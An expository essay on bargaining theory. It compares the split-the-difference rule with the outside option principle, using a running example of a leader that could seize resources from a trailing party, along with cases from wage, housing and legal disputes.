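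Without any outside options, this product is largest at an equal split, where it is 0.25. If the leader can seize 0.4, the equal split is still available and the parties still choose it. This illustrates Nash's fourth condition, that removing deals the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal. If the leader can seize 0.6, the equal split is no longer available. The product falls from 0.24 at x = 0.6 to 0.21 at x = 0.7 and 0.1875 at x = 0.75, so the remaining deal with the largest product gives the leader 0.6.

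Under both views, the deal therefore maximizes a product of gains. The payoffs from a seizure are the baseline for measuring those gains in the first view, but in the second they only rule out deals that a party would not accept.

Binmore and Eguia think the first use is sound if a single failure ends the talks, as it does in Nash's demand game. But in most negotiations a party can answer a "final" offer with another offer before anyone has time to leave. They therefore think the alternating-offers game fits wage bargaining much better.

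### When both parties could leave

The trailing party may also have somewhere else to go. Let e2 be its outside option. Binmore and colleagues give the shares for the case in which the two options together come to less than 2δ/(1 + δ), a limit that is 0.947 when δ is 0.9 and approaches the whole total as the rounds get shorter. At most one of the options can then exceed δ/(1 + δ), and nobody leaves. A leader that moves first gets:

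- 1/(1 + δ) if neither option exceeds δ/(1 + δ)
- 1 − δ(1 − e) if only its own option does
- 1 − e2 if only the trailing party's option does

In the last case, δ drops out because the trailing party can leave as soon as it refuses the leader's first offer, so it loses nothing by waiting.

The running example falls under the middle case even if the trailing party can start the fight itself and keep 0.1. That 0.1 has no effect on the deal, because the deal already gives the trailing party far more. If a fight would leave it with nothing instead, the deal would stay the same, whereas on the first view its share would fall by 0.05.

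*Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) gives an example with options on both sides. A graduate and an employer can produce $1 together. The graduate could earn a wage w elsewhere, and the employer could hire an equally good graduate for a higher wage w′. Under the principle, the employer pays w if w is above 50 cents, w′ if w′ is below 50 cents, and 50 cents otherwise. If w is 30 cents and w′ is 90 cents, the wage is 50 cents, whereas split-the-difference would give 60 cents. If w′ falls to 40 cents, the employer's option binds and the wage falls to 40 cents, which is more than the 35 cents the graduate would get under split-the-difference.

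Talamàs points out that the principle takes the outside wages as given, even though they may result from bargaining with somebody else. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 70 and everyone is very patient, the principle predicts a sale to the first buyer for 70. Abreu and Manea find that any price from 50 to 100 is possible in subgame-perfect equilibrium, and they need further conditions to get 70. The same difficulty would arise for a leader whose alternative was an alliance with a third party, but not for one that can take 0.6 by itself, because nobody else has to agree to that.

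If the two options add up to more than the total, no deal can match both, and at least one party will leave. Muthoo's example is a couple whose payoffs from divorce add up to more than their marriage can give them, so both can gain by divorcing. A single seizure cannot create this situation, because the leader and the trailing party cannot end up with more than 1 between them. But it could arise if each party had an advantage when it struck first. If the leader could get 0.6 that way and the trailing party 0.5, the options would add up to 1.1, and no peaceful division could give both parties as much.

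An option can affect the division even before its holder can use it. Cunyat describes a 1994 model by Rubio in which the value of leaving changes over time. The option makes a difference if it exceeds δ/(1 + δ) in any round in which its holder could leave. Suppose that δ is 0.9, the trailing party makes the first offer, and the leader can seize nothing today but can seize 0.6 from two rounds later. The trailing party would then have to offer it 0.6. One round earlier, the leader makes the offer and can claim 0.64, so today it refuses anything less than 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576. Without the prospect of a lead, it would accept 0.474. Each additional round of waiting for the lead reduces the extra amount the leader can demand by a tenth.

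### How far apart the two predictions are

With short rounds, the two views give these shares for the three leads considered earlier, with the leader's figure first:

| The lead | No-deal payoffs | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out | Leader's loss under deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 |
| As in the main example | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.15 |
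| Strong | 0.9 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.05 |

The difference is easiest to follow when a seizure would leave the trailing party with nothing. Split-the-difference then gives the leader (1 + e)/2. Deal-me-out gives it one half or e, whichever is larger. Subtracting the second from the first gives

e/2 if e is less than one half

(1 − e)/2 if e is more than one half

The difference between the two views rises with e until e is one half, then falls. It peaks at a quarter of the total, because a leader that could seize exactly half gets 0.75 on the first view and 0.5 on the second. The views agree if the leader could seize nothing, or could seize everything without waste. If a seizure would leave the trailing party with 0.1, the difference still peaks when e is one half, but the peak is 0.2.

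The choice between the two views changes the shares most, in absolute terms, when the leader's advantage is moderate. A leader who could take 0.99 and leave the other party nothing gets 0.995 on the first view and 0.99 on the second. The trailing party may still care a great deal about this difference, since the second view doubles its share from 0.005 to 0.01.

The leader's incentive to become stronger also differs between the two views. Suppose again that a seizure would leave the trailing party with nothing. If the leader increases what it could seize from 0.2 to 0.4, its share rises by 0.1 on the first view and doesn't change on the second. If it goes from 0.6 to 0.8, its share rises by 0.1 on the first view and 0.2 on the second. As the amount it could seize goes from nothing to everything, its share rises from 0.5 to 1 on both views, but on the second view all of that increase comes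 after the leader can already seize half.

### The trailing party gets the whole gain

Under deal-me-out, when the leader's option binds, the leader gets 0.6 with or without a deal, so the trailing party gets the whole gain of 0.3 even though it could do nothing to stop an attack.

When the leader's option binds, the trailing party gets 1 − e on the second view. If a seizure would leave it with nothing, split-the-difference gives it half of that, (1 − e)/2. The second view therefore gives it twice as much whenever the leader could seize more than half but not everything. In the main example, the second view gives the trailing party only 1.6 times as much, because split-the-difference also counts the 0.1 it would keep in a fight.

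The leader can still argue, as in the first view, that peace needs its consent too. The trailing party's best answer is that a leader denied half of the gain could only attack, which would leave it no better off, or go on refusing, which would make it lose something in every round. Neither gives the trailing party a reason to raise its offer. The leader cannot hold the trailing party to 0.25 in the same way, because the trailing party can refuse, offer 0.6 and keep 0.4. To claim part of the gain, the leader would need a way to make its refusal final, and the rules of this game do not give it one.

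The argument requires the trailing party to know what the leader could seize. An offer of exactly 0.6 leaves the leader indifferent between a deal and an attack, so a small mistake could start a fight. Suppose that the trailing party can make only one offer, thinks the leader is equally likely to be able to seize 0.6 or 0.65, and would keep 0.1 after an attack in either case. If it offers 0.6, it has an even chance of keeping 0.4 or 0.1, which is worth 0.25 on average. If it offers 0.65, it keeps 0.35 for certain, so it should make the larger offer. A leader that could really seize only 0.6 would then get 0.05 of the gain, which is still less than the 0.15 it would get on the first view.

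Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, finds another exception. The principle can fail altogether when leaving would waste almost nothing and the party with the outside option can leave in any round, even after the other side has refused that party's offer. With a waste of 0.3, as in the main example, the principle holds in his game when δ is above 0.8.

### Does a better alternative always bring a better deal?

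Muthoo argues that finding a better alternative before negotiating does not always lead to a better deal, although people often tell negotiators it will. An employee on £65,001 a year gains nothing by telling her employer about an offer of £65,000. The employer can reply that she would be worse off if she left, so he has no reason to pay her more. If the offer rose to £70,000, he would have to match it, but only because she would otherwise leave.

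Making the other side's alternative worse may not help either. In another of Muthoo's examples, a corrupt policeman catches a thief who has stolen a million dollars, and the two bargain over a bribe. If the policeman reports the thief, the thief loses the money and pays a penalty, and the policeman gets nothing. Since the policeman would rather have any bribe than nothing, his threat to report the thief is empty. If they are equally impatient, the bribe is half a million dollars, whatever the penalty. The split-the-difference rule would instead set the bribe at $750,000 if the penalty were as bad for the thief as losing another half a million.

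A leader that could do enormous damage but would gain little from it is in the policeman's position. If the leader would get only 0.2 by attacking, it still gets half of the total, whether the attack would leave the trailing party with 0.3 or with nothing. Under Nash's theory of threats, the leader gets more if it can hurt the other party more, but under deal-me-out this ability doesn't help unless the leader would actually want to attack.

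In some games, an alternative can even make its holder worse off. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who can break off the talks and sell on the spot market. This limits how far a buyer who places a low value on the good can use delay, and the seller can end up with less than if it could not leave. The result depends on strategic delay, which does not occur in the equilibrium of the alternating-offers game with known values. In that game, a better alternative never hurts the leader, though it does not always help.

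Looking for alternatives can still be worthwhile because negotiators rarely know in advance how much they will get. An outside offer worth 0.55 is useless to a party that would have got 0.6 anyway, but it adds 0.05 for a party that would have got only 0.5. If a party does not know which case it is in, the offer is worth having, and a better offer is more likely to bind. This is compatible with the outside option principle because it concerns what to do before the ordinary share is known.

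A second reply is more damaging to the principle's use in practice, because talks sometimes end by accident. Suppose Aruna and Mohan run a small risk each day that the housing market will pick up and end their talks. Aruna would then make £3,000 by selling to somebody else, and Mohan would make £7,000 by buying another house. These profits leave £10,000 of their £20,000 gain to bargain over. If they are equally patient and equally averse to risk, they will split it equally, which gives a price of £58,000. If Aruna's profit after the accident were £8,000, the price would be £60,500. Her alternative raises the price even though it is worth less than the £10,000 profit she would make from an ordinary sale at £60,000.

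A defender of the principle can accept this result and keep the argument about threats. Aruna's alternative raises her price because the market may force it on her, so she doesn't have to persuade Mohan that she would choose it. A leader that could get 0.4 from a war it would have to start on purpose cannot use that figure to get more than half. But if the same war could start by accident on any day of talks, the 0.4 counts as a breakdown payoff, even though the leader would never choose to fight.

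## Whether the advantage pays during the talks or only after they end

The same no-deal payoffs can lead to different deals, depending on whether an accident would end the talks or a party would choose to leave. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2002), in *Book Review of “Bargaining Theory with Applications” (Muthoo, 1999)*, give an example in which two parties are dividing 100 and would get 10 and 70 without a deal. If delay costs them nothing but an accident may end the talks, they agree on 20 and 80. If delay is equally costly to both and they would get the no-deal amounts only by choosing to leave, they agree on 30 and 70.

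Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) explained this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by comparing two versions of the alternating-offers game. The parties want to settle in one version because a later deal is worth less to them, and in the other because the talks may break down. Each version has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in both the deal approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the two versions need different disagreement points. In a later survey, Binmore and colleagues gave the general rule that the disagreement point is what the parties would get if they kept refusing each other's offers, including anything that chance might bring them in the meantime. It excludes what they could get by leaving.

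### Why an accident counts when a threat does not

Suppose that the leader and the trailing party don't mind waiting, but that after every refusal there is a probability α that the talks collapse into a struggle, which gives them 0.6 and 0.1. As before, x is the leader's share when the leader proposes and y is the leader's share when the trailing party proposes. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, solves this game with two conditions of indifference, which here become

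y = (1 − α)x + 0.6α

1 − x = (1 − α)(1 − y) + 0.1α

If α is 0.1, the leader gets 0.758 when it proposes first and 0.742 when it does not. If α is 0.01, it gets 0.751 and 0.749 respectively. As α falls, both figures approach 0.75, the split-the-difference share.

This result doesn't depend on anyone making a threat, as with the sale of Aruna's house. Refusing an offer gives the leader some chance of ending up with 0.6, so the value of refusing depends partly on that payoff. Osborne points out that a higher breakdown payoff therefore always raises a party's share.

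A one in a hundred chance of breakdown has about the same effect as a one in ten chance. The risk of breakdown is the only reason to settle in this game, so a smaller risk makes both parties less eager to agree. Their eagerness falls in the same proportion, so neither gains on the other.

Attitudes to risk now matter as patience did before. Muthoo explains that the party that dislikes risk more is keener to avoid a breakdown, and the other party can use this to get a larger share. Suppose the trailing party values each share at its square root, so that it would be as happy with a certain quarter of the total as with an even chance of getting all of it. The Nash solution then gives it 0.236 instead of 0.25.

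Many things can end talks without a decision to end them. Muthoo mentions negotiators who get fed up and walk out at an unpredictable moment. Osborne and Rubinstein add the case of government leaders who threaten to halt the talks and are then trapped by their own threat.

### When delay is costly too

Most real talks combine the two pressures. Let λ be the breakdown rate, so that λ = 0.10 means roughly a one-in-ten chance of collapse in a year. Let ρ be the discount rate, so that ρ = 0.05 means that a share loses about 5% of its value for each year the parties wait. A party gets nothing while the talks continue and b if they collapse.

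To find the disagreement payoff, suppose the parties refuse every offer, and let q be what this is worth to one of them today. In a short round of length τ, the talks collapse with probability λτ and the party gets b. Otherwise it is in the same position as before, one round later, and that is worth (1 − ρτ)q today. So

q = λτb + (1 − λτ)(1 − ρτ)q

Multiplying out and dividing by τ gives (λ + ρ)q − λρτq = λb. The term that still contains τ disappears as the rounds get shorter, which leaves

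q = λb / (λ + ρ)

Binmore and colleagues reach the same formula by adding up the discounted chances of a collapse in every future round.

If λ is tiny compared with ρ, the talks would rarely collapse before delay had used up most of the value. Then q is close to 0, and equally patient parties split the total equally. If ρ is tiny compared with λ, a collapse would come long before delay mattered, so q is close to b and the parties split the difference.

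With λ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, two thirds of each breakdown payoff counts. The leader's 0.6 becomes 0.4 and the trailing party's 0.1 becomes about 0.067. The leader's share is then (1 + 0.4 − 0.067)/2, or about 0.67, between the 0.6 it would get under deal-me-out and the 0.75 it would get under split-the-difference. With monthly offers, the leader gets 0.669 if it proposes first and 0.665 if the trailing party does.

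The cost of delay shows why the parties settle there. In the alternating-offers game, the trailing party offers the leader y because y now is worth the same as x a round later. Waiting a round for x therefore costs the leader x − y. By the same reasoning, waiting a round for 1 − y costs the trailing party x − y as well. The equilibrium is the division at which delay costs both parties the same amount. In the example, delay costs them the following amounts per year:

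| Leader's share | Cost of delay to the leader | Cost of delay to the trailing party |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 0.67 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.053 | 0.028 |

At 0.75, for instance, the leader loses 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 a year to discounting and another 0.015 to a one-in-ten chance of dropping from 0.75 to 0.6. The trailing party loses only about half as much by waiting, so it can hold out for a better offer. At 0.6, the leader is the one that can hold out.

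The ratio between the two rates matters more than their size. If both parties discounted the future at only 0.1% a year, a 1% annual risk of collapse would make 91% of the breakdown payoffs count, and the leader would get 0.73. Very patient negotiators can therefore end up close to split-the-difference even if a collapse is unlikely in any given year.

If one party is more patient, the two no longer split the gain equally. Binmore and colleagues show that each party's bargaining power is then 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is its own discount rate. Suppose the trailing party's rate is 0.20 and the leader's is 0.05. The disagreement payoffs are 0.033 for the trailing party and 0.4 for the leader, who also gets two thirds of the remaining 0.567, for a total share of 0.78. If the rates are swapped, the leader's share falls to 0.44, unless it can leave and get more. So the leader's share is guaranteed to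 lie between an equal split and split-the-difference only if the two are equally patient.

### Income while the talks go on

The discussion so far has assumed that neither party earns anything until the talks end in a deal or a collapse. In a strike, both sides usually earn something while they are still bargaining. Binmore and colleagues say the disagreement payoffs in wage talks should be what the two sides receive while the strike lasts.

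Suppose a plant earns 100 a day for the workers and the firm to share. During a strike, the workers live on 20 a day from the union's strike fund, and the firm makes 10 a day by selling from stock. An agreement adds 70 a day to their combined income. If the two sides are equally patient, they split that gain equally, and the workers get 20 + 35 = 55. Permanent jobs elsewhere at 45 a day would not change the workers' share. If those jobs paid 60, the firm would have to pay 60 too.

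A bigger strike fund helps the union, and a bigger inventory helps the firm. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who got Britain's Coal Board to build up a year's supply of coal before a confrontation with the miners' union. The stockpile reduced the Board's losses while it waited for an agreement, but did not improve its outside option.

A technological lead can do the same. Suppose that no accident can end the talks and that the leader's technology earns it 0.02 a year from the disputed resources until the parties settle. At a discount rate of 0.05, an endless income of 0.02 a year is worth 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 today. If the trailing party earns nothing, the leader gets (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The trailing party has to take this income into account because the leader collects it simply by refusing offers. If the leader could get the same 0.4 only by attacking, it would have to settle for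 half.

If the leader has an income and there is also a risk of collapse, the two combine easily. An income of f a year adds fτ to what a party gets in a round of length τ, so the formula becomes

q = (f + λb) / (λ + ρ)

With the earlier rates and breakdown payoffs, an income of 0.01 a year raises the leader's disagreement payoff from 0.4 to 0.467 and the leader's share from 0.67 to 0.70.

Income affects the bargain only if a deal would end it. If the leader earns 0.02 a year from its own factories and will keep them with or without a deal, refusing an offer brings it no extra income, so its share of the disputed total stays the same.

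A leader might also permanently take part of the total during the talks. Suppose it takes 0.02 of the total each year, so that nothing is left to bargain over after fifty years. These gains are worth about 0.37 today, because most of them come late. The leader would get about 0.68 in a deal signed now.

The income can strengthen the leader's position before it starts. If the leader will earn nothing for two years and 0.03 a year after that, the income will be worth 0.6 when it begins and is worth 0.54 today, so the leader can already claim 0.77. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* applies this kind of backward reasoning to labour disputes in which the threat payoffs change at a known date.

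A party can often choose the impasse payoffs, which the discussion so far has taken as given. According to *Determinants of US Labor Disputes*, American unions choose between a strike and a "holdout", in which the members keep working while the talks continue. If inflation has reduced the real value of the old wage, holding out becomes less attractive and the union is more likely to strike.

This choice can prevent the theory from making a unique prediction. Osborne and Rubinstein describe models in which the union decides after every refused offer whether to strike or to work at the old wage. If everyone expects it to keep working, the firm has no reason to offer a rise. But if everyone expects it to strike, and to lose its credibility if it doesn't, the union may have good reason to strike and the firm to pay more. These models have many equilibria, some with strikes before an agreement,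 and *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* supports this finding. The same difficulty arises when a leader decides from month to month how hard to press its advantage, because the formula gives the leader's share only after the modeller has decided what the leader would do during the impasse.

### One lead can count in two ways

Whether a party's advantage is a disagreement payoff or an outside option depends on whether the party can enjoy it during the talks or only after ending them. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates this with a woman selling her house. She can live in it while she bargains, so the pleasure of living there is a disagreement payoff. An offer from another buyer is an outside option, because she can accept it only by ending the talks with the first buyer.

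In two of Wickelgren's legal cases, one side has the right to a court order that makes the other carry out its contract. In the first, a mining company has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. This would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both can gain if he accepts money instead. Splitting the difference would give him $19,000, his $8,000 plus half of their $22,000 joint gain. Wickelgren argues that the farmer should expect only $8,000. The farmer receives nothing during the talks, and restoring the land ends them, so the company can offer him $8,000 and wait.

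In the second case, a buyer wants to get out of a long contract to purchase coal. If the court makes the buyer keep purchasing, the seller earns its profit every month while the two negotiate an end to the contract. Wickelgren thinks split-the-difference is appropriate here. His test is whether using the right now leaves less of it to use later. Each load of topsoil reduces the work the company still has to do, but a month after a coal delivery the parties are in the same position as before.

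The same test separates the uses of a technological lead. Income the leader collects each month is like the coal contract. A single seizure that settles the matter is like the topsoil, at least if only the leader's decision can bring it about. One lead may provide both, and it may also make an accidental war more likely or change who would win one. Those last two effects enter the formula through λ and b.

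Other advantages can also pay either during the talks or only after they end. Rosenkranz and Schmitz mention a country in dispute with a foreign bank over its debt. If the two cannot agree, the country can consume its own produce or trade it abroad, where the bank can seize part of it. Muthoo's textbook models these possibilities both ways.

*Outside Options*, a chapter of that textbook (Muthoo 2009), combines an option to leave and a risk of breakdown in one game. For such games with short rounds, Binmore and colleagues first find the Nash solution from the disagreement payoffs, taking the risk of breakdown into account, and then apply the outside option principle to the result.

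Suppose the leader can seize 0.6 whenever it likes, and that an accidental war would also leave the parties with 0.6 and 0.1. With ρ at 0.05, the leader's share depends on the annual breakdown rate as follows:

| Breakdown rate λ | Disagreement payoffs | Leader's share if it cannot leave | Leader's share if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
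| 0.05 | 0.30 and 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The option to seize matters only if λ is below about 0.033, or one collapse every thirty years on average. Above that rate, the risk of accidental war already raises the leader's share above 0.6, so it gains nothing from being able to start the war itself. For the weak lead, with no-deal payoffs of 0.4 and 0.1, the option never changes the leader's share, but at λ = 0.10 the risk of accidental war still raises that share from 0.5 to 0.6.

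An accidental war may give the leader less than a planned attack would, and Binmore and colleagues assume that it does. Suppose an accidental war would give the leader 0.4 and the trailing party 0.2. With a breakdown rate of 0.10, the leader's bargaining share would be only 0.57. Its option to seize 0.6 would then bind, so the deal would again give the leader 0.6 and the trailing party 0.4.

Once an option binds, the impasse payoffs stop mattering. Muthoo's example is a marriage in which the wife suffers less than her husband when they are at odds. This normally gets her a better deal at home. If the husband becomes attractive enough to others to do well out of a divorce, her advantage disappears, because she must match what he could get by leaving. The trailing party could lose an advantage in the same way. Suppose its savings let it sit out a long impasse in comfort, which is worth 0.2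 to it, while the leader earns nothing. If nobody could leave, the trailing party would get 0.6. If the leader can seize 0.6, the trailing party gets 0.4, as it would without savings.

The table also shows why the leader might make the talks more dangerous. By raising λ from 0.05 to 0.10, it gains another 0.04 without having to convince anyone that it would attack. This carries no risk for the leader in the model, because the parties agree at once and the accident never happens. Real negotiators take time to agree, so a leader that doubles the risk of war is twice as likely to end up in one before the talks finish.

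### What a modeller would need to find out

The most useful facts about a negotiation are therefore what each side gains and loses from a month of delay. The losses include the value a deal loses by coming later and anything a party spends to keep the dispute going. The gains include any income that a deal would stop. If the leader's technology brings in nothing until the dispute is over, its ability to win a war is a poor guide to how long it can keep refusing offers. If the technology raises the leader's monthly income during the dispute, the trailing party should expect to concede more, even if the leader has no wish to fight.

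The modeller also needs to know whether the talks can end by accident rather than by anyone's decision, how likely that is, and what each side would then have. In the main example, the leader's correct predicted share is 0.67. A modeller who wrongly rules out accidents predicts 0.6, and one who treats them as the only reason to settle predicts 0.75. Overestimating the leader's breakdown payoff by 0.1 changes its predicted share by only 0.03.

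Past talks can give some idea of the breakdown rate λ. If λ were 0.10, talks would have only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting twenty years without a collapse, so a long record without one suggests a lower rate. That record is weaker evidence if the leader's technology has recently changed how a clash might start. The leader's warnings are not much help either, because it has a reason to exaggerate the risk whenever a collapse would leave it ahead of the trailing party.

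## Who may leave the talks, when, and with what commitment

The proof of the outside option principle assumes that a party can leave only just after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a chance to match its outside option. But suppose the leader can attack after the trailing party refuses its offer and before the trailing party can make a counteroffer. The leader's offer may then be its last, and the trailing party has to choose between accepting it and fighting.

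*Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares two bargaining situations, using Avner Shaked's names for them. In a bazaar, only the party that has received an offer can leave after refusing it. In a high-tech market, the party that made the offer can leave too, so a trader can hang up the telephone before hearing a counteroffer, whereas a customer walking away from a carpet seller in a bazaar can still hear the seller call out a lower price.

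### Leaving after the other side refuses

Cunyat sets out a model that Shaked published in 1994. One party has an outside option and can take it only after the other has refused its offer. Leaving gives the other party nothing. Let the leader be the party with the option, and let e again be what it could seize. If the trailing party makes the first offer and δ is 0.9, the results are:

- If e is below δ²/(1 + δ), which is 0.426, the leader gets 0.474, the same as if it could not leave.
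- If e is between 0.426 and δ², which is 0.81, any share from e/δ to δ can be an equilibrium.
- If e is above 0.81, the leader gets 0.9.

A leader that could seize 0.4 still gains nothing by threatening to attack, but one that could seize 0.6 may get anything from 0.667 to 0.9, compared with exactly 0.6 in a bazaar. With very short rounds, the range is from 0.6 to the total.

The range is so wide because the leader's threat is credible only under certain expectations. After a refusal, the leader can get 0.6 by leaving. If it expects to get everything when it next makes an offer, two rounds later, staying is worth 0.81, so it stays. If it expects to settle for 0.667 in the next round, staying is worth only 0.6, the same as leaving, so it is willing to leave. For the leader to get 0.9, both parties must therefore believe that a leader who stays after a refusal has shown weakness and will have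 to accept 0.667. If they believe something else, the leader may get less, and subgame perfection does not determine which belief they should hold.

In *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* (Ponsatí and Sákovics, 1998), either party can leave after any refusal. Even if leaving gives both of them nothing, the game has a continuum of equilibria, some with long delays. When the discount factor δ is 0.9, the party that makes the first offer can get any share from 0.1 to 1. If neither could leave, it would get 0.526.

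The right to leave can matter even when a party that leaves gets nothing. This can happen when each party expects whoever makes an offer to leave if the other refuses. A party whose offer has just been refused then expects that, if it stays, it will face a final offer in the next round and get nothing from it. It loses nothing by leaving now, so it may as well carry out its threat.

With options worth 0.6 and 0.1, a leader that moves first can get anything from 0.64 to 0.9. With very short rounds the range is 0.6 to 0.9, so the leader may get any share of the 0.3 gain, from none to all. A leader whose option is worth only 0.4 may get anything from 0.4 to 0.9, so it can do worse than the equal split it would get if nobody could leave. The equilibrium is unique only if one party's option is worth more than the best it could get by staying. In the main example that happens only when δ is below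 two thirds, and the leader then gets 0.9 by moving first.

Bargaining can have many equilibria even if only one party can leave, as long as that party can do so after any refusal. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* considers a worker who has a better offer from another firm and asks his employer for a rise. If both are patient enough, any wage from the outside offer up to the entire surplus can be an equilibrium, and sometimes the worker leaves.

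Ponsatí and Sákovics (2001), in *Randomly available outside options in bargaining*, make the option to leave available only at random times, and still find a continuum of equilibria for options of intermediate size. When the options are more valuable, the parties may delay agreement without threatening each other, because they are waiting for a chance to leave. Cunyat describes a model based on work by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel in which each offer a party makes raises what the other would get by leaving. A generous opening offer would give the other side a reason to leave at once, so both parties begin with offers they know the other will refuse.

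The outcome between the leader and the trailing party depends largely on how quickly the leader could attack after a refusal. If the leader needed weeks of visible preparation, the trailing party could offer 0.6 in the meantime, much as in a bazaar. If the leader could strike within minutes, 0.6 would be only the low end of what the leader might get.

### When leaving wastes little

In many of these equilibria, an earlier refusal changes what the parties expect later. Watson rules this out by looking only at stationary equilibria, in which behaviour in a round does not depend on the date or on earlier rounds. He finds that the principle can fail even then. In his game, only the leader can leave, and can do so after any refusal. If the leader leaves, the trailing party gets something too. Chance decides who makes the offer in each round, and here both parties are equally likely to be chosen.

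Suppose a leader could seize 0.8 in a fight, which would leave the trailing party with 0.1. If everyone expects the leader to leave the talks after any refusal, it can claim 0.9 when it makes the offer, since the trailing party would get no more by refusing. When the trailing party makes the offer, it gives the leader 0.8. On average the leader gets 0.85, the split-the-difference share.

The leader will carry out this threat only if leaving, which is worth 0.8, is better than waiting another round for 0.85. When δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.765, so the leader would leave, and the threat gets it 0.85. When δ is 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.84, so a threat always to leave is not credible. In the only stationary equilibrium, the leader leaves after a refusal with a probability of about 7%, which makes leaving and staying equally good for it. Its share is then 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81.

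In general, leaving is at least as good as waiting for the split-the-difference share if a fight would waste no more than

2e(1 − δ)/δ

For a leader that could seize 0.8, this limit is about 0.18 when δ is 0.9 and 0.016 when δ is 0.99. The fight in the example wastes 0.1, which is below the limit when δ is 0.9 but above it when δ is 0.99.

Watson's theorem divides the possible options into four regions. In the table, an option is small if it is worth at most δ/2, and the waste is small if it is at most the limit above.

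| Region | Leader's option | Waste | Leader's share | Example when δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Large | One half | Options 0.4 and 0.1: 0.5 |
| B | Large | Large | e/δ | Options 0.6 and 0.1: 0.667 |
| C | Small | Small | Split-the-difference, e/δ or one half | Options 0.4 and 0.55: 0.425, 0.444 or 0.5 |
| D | Large | Small | Split-the-difference | Options 0.8 and 0.1: 0.85 |

The principle holds in region A and approximately in region B, where e/δ approaches e as the rounds get shorter. In region C, the leader can do worse than it would without any option. If both parties expect the leader to leave after a refusal, waiting for 0.425 is worth only 0.38 to it, so it does prefer to leave for 0.4. The trailing party would get 0.55 if the leader left, so it refuses anything less.

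A contract can leave one party with more than half, though it is hard to imagine a seizure that leaves its victim with that much. In Watson's example, an inventor can develop a product worth 10 to a manufacturer, or one worth 2 if she invests less. Without a contract, they split the value equally. Investing more raises her payment from 1 to 5, so she won't do so if the extra investment costs more than 4.

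Now suppose the manufacturer has promised to pay her 9 if it launches the product. If she has invested, the manufacturer can launch, pay her 9 and keep 1, and in one equilibrium she gets the 9. If she has not invested, the manufacturer would lose 7 by launching, so they renegotiate and get 1 each. Investing therefore raises what she receives by 8, the full value it adds. In another equilibrium they split the 10 equally, so the contract works only if they do not expect that equilibrium.

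Watson's theorem covers only stationary equilibria, and he assumes that the leader's choice to leave does not depend on which offer either party has just refused. He notes that without these restrictions, Osborne and Rubinstein found several equilibria in a similar game when the outside option is large, even if leaving gives the other party nothing. Still, his result suggests that the principle works best when war would be destructive and talks are rapid, and worst when a takeover would waste almost nothing.

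### Choosing between two buyers

Abreu and Manea examine how much the principle depends on stationary behaviour, which is a strong assumption. In their model, a seller faces two buyers who value the good at 100 and 70. She chooses which buyer to approach in each round, and chance decides whether she or the buyer names a price. If behaviour need not be stationary, she can get anything from 50 to 100 instead of the predicted 70.

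The price can fall below 70 if the seller is too likely to return to the buyer she has just failed to agree with. In one equilibrium with a price of about 60, when δ is 0.99, she returns with a probability of 99.5% if that was the first buyer and 95% if it was the second. Each buyer therefore has little fear of losing her to the other, so having a second buyer barely helps her.

The seller can get more than 70 from the first buyer by threatening to delay. If he refuses her price, she spends several rounds in talks with the second buyer that both know will fail, then comes back. When the parties are very patient, a threat of two wasted rounds supports a price of 75, and a threat of eight supports 90. The first buyer believes the threat because everyone would expect the price to fall to 70 if she came back early. This can work even if the second buyer values the good at only 40, although the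 outside option principle implies that his presence should then make no difference.

Abreu and Manea restore the principle with two conditions. First, failing to agree with a buyer must not make him enormously more likely, relative to the other buyer, to get the good eventually. This rules out extreme loyalty, as in the equilibrium with a price of 60, where the odds that the first buyer gets the good can be about 1 to 19 before a failed meeting with him and 197 to 1 after it. Second, the seller must never approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail, which rules out the threat to waste time. When both conditions hold, the price approaches 70 as the parties become more patient, but neither condition is enough to ensure this by itself.

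These conditions are weaker than requiring the parties to ignore the past altogether. Abreu and Manea find them plausible but do not insist on them. They suggest that researchers judge in each application whether a seller often returns to a buyer who has refused her, and whether a failed meeting is good or bad news for her.

The range of possible prices is wide partly because the seller chooses which buyer to meet. If she meets buyers at random instead, she can't avoid the first buyer for long. When the second buyer values the good at 40, the price must then be about 50. When the second buyer values it at 70, prices up to 100 are still possible, as are some slightly below 67, but Abreu and Manea prove that very patient parties can't settle below 60.

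### Binding oneself to a final offer

In every equilibrium so far, a party that threatens to leave must be willing to do it when the time comes. This requirement no longer applies if the leader can bind itself in advance. Suppose it commits to attack unless it gets 0.89. The trailing party accepts, because it gets 0.11 by accepting and only 0.1 by refusing, and the leader takes nearly all of the gain.

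The amount the leader could seize no longer affects what it can demand. A leader that could seize only 0.4 can also demand 0.89, as long as an attack would still leave the trailing party with 0.1 and the commitment is beyond doubt. Likewise, the policeman who would gain nothing by reporting a thief could demand far more than half of the loot if he could bind himself to report the thief unless he received that share.

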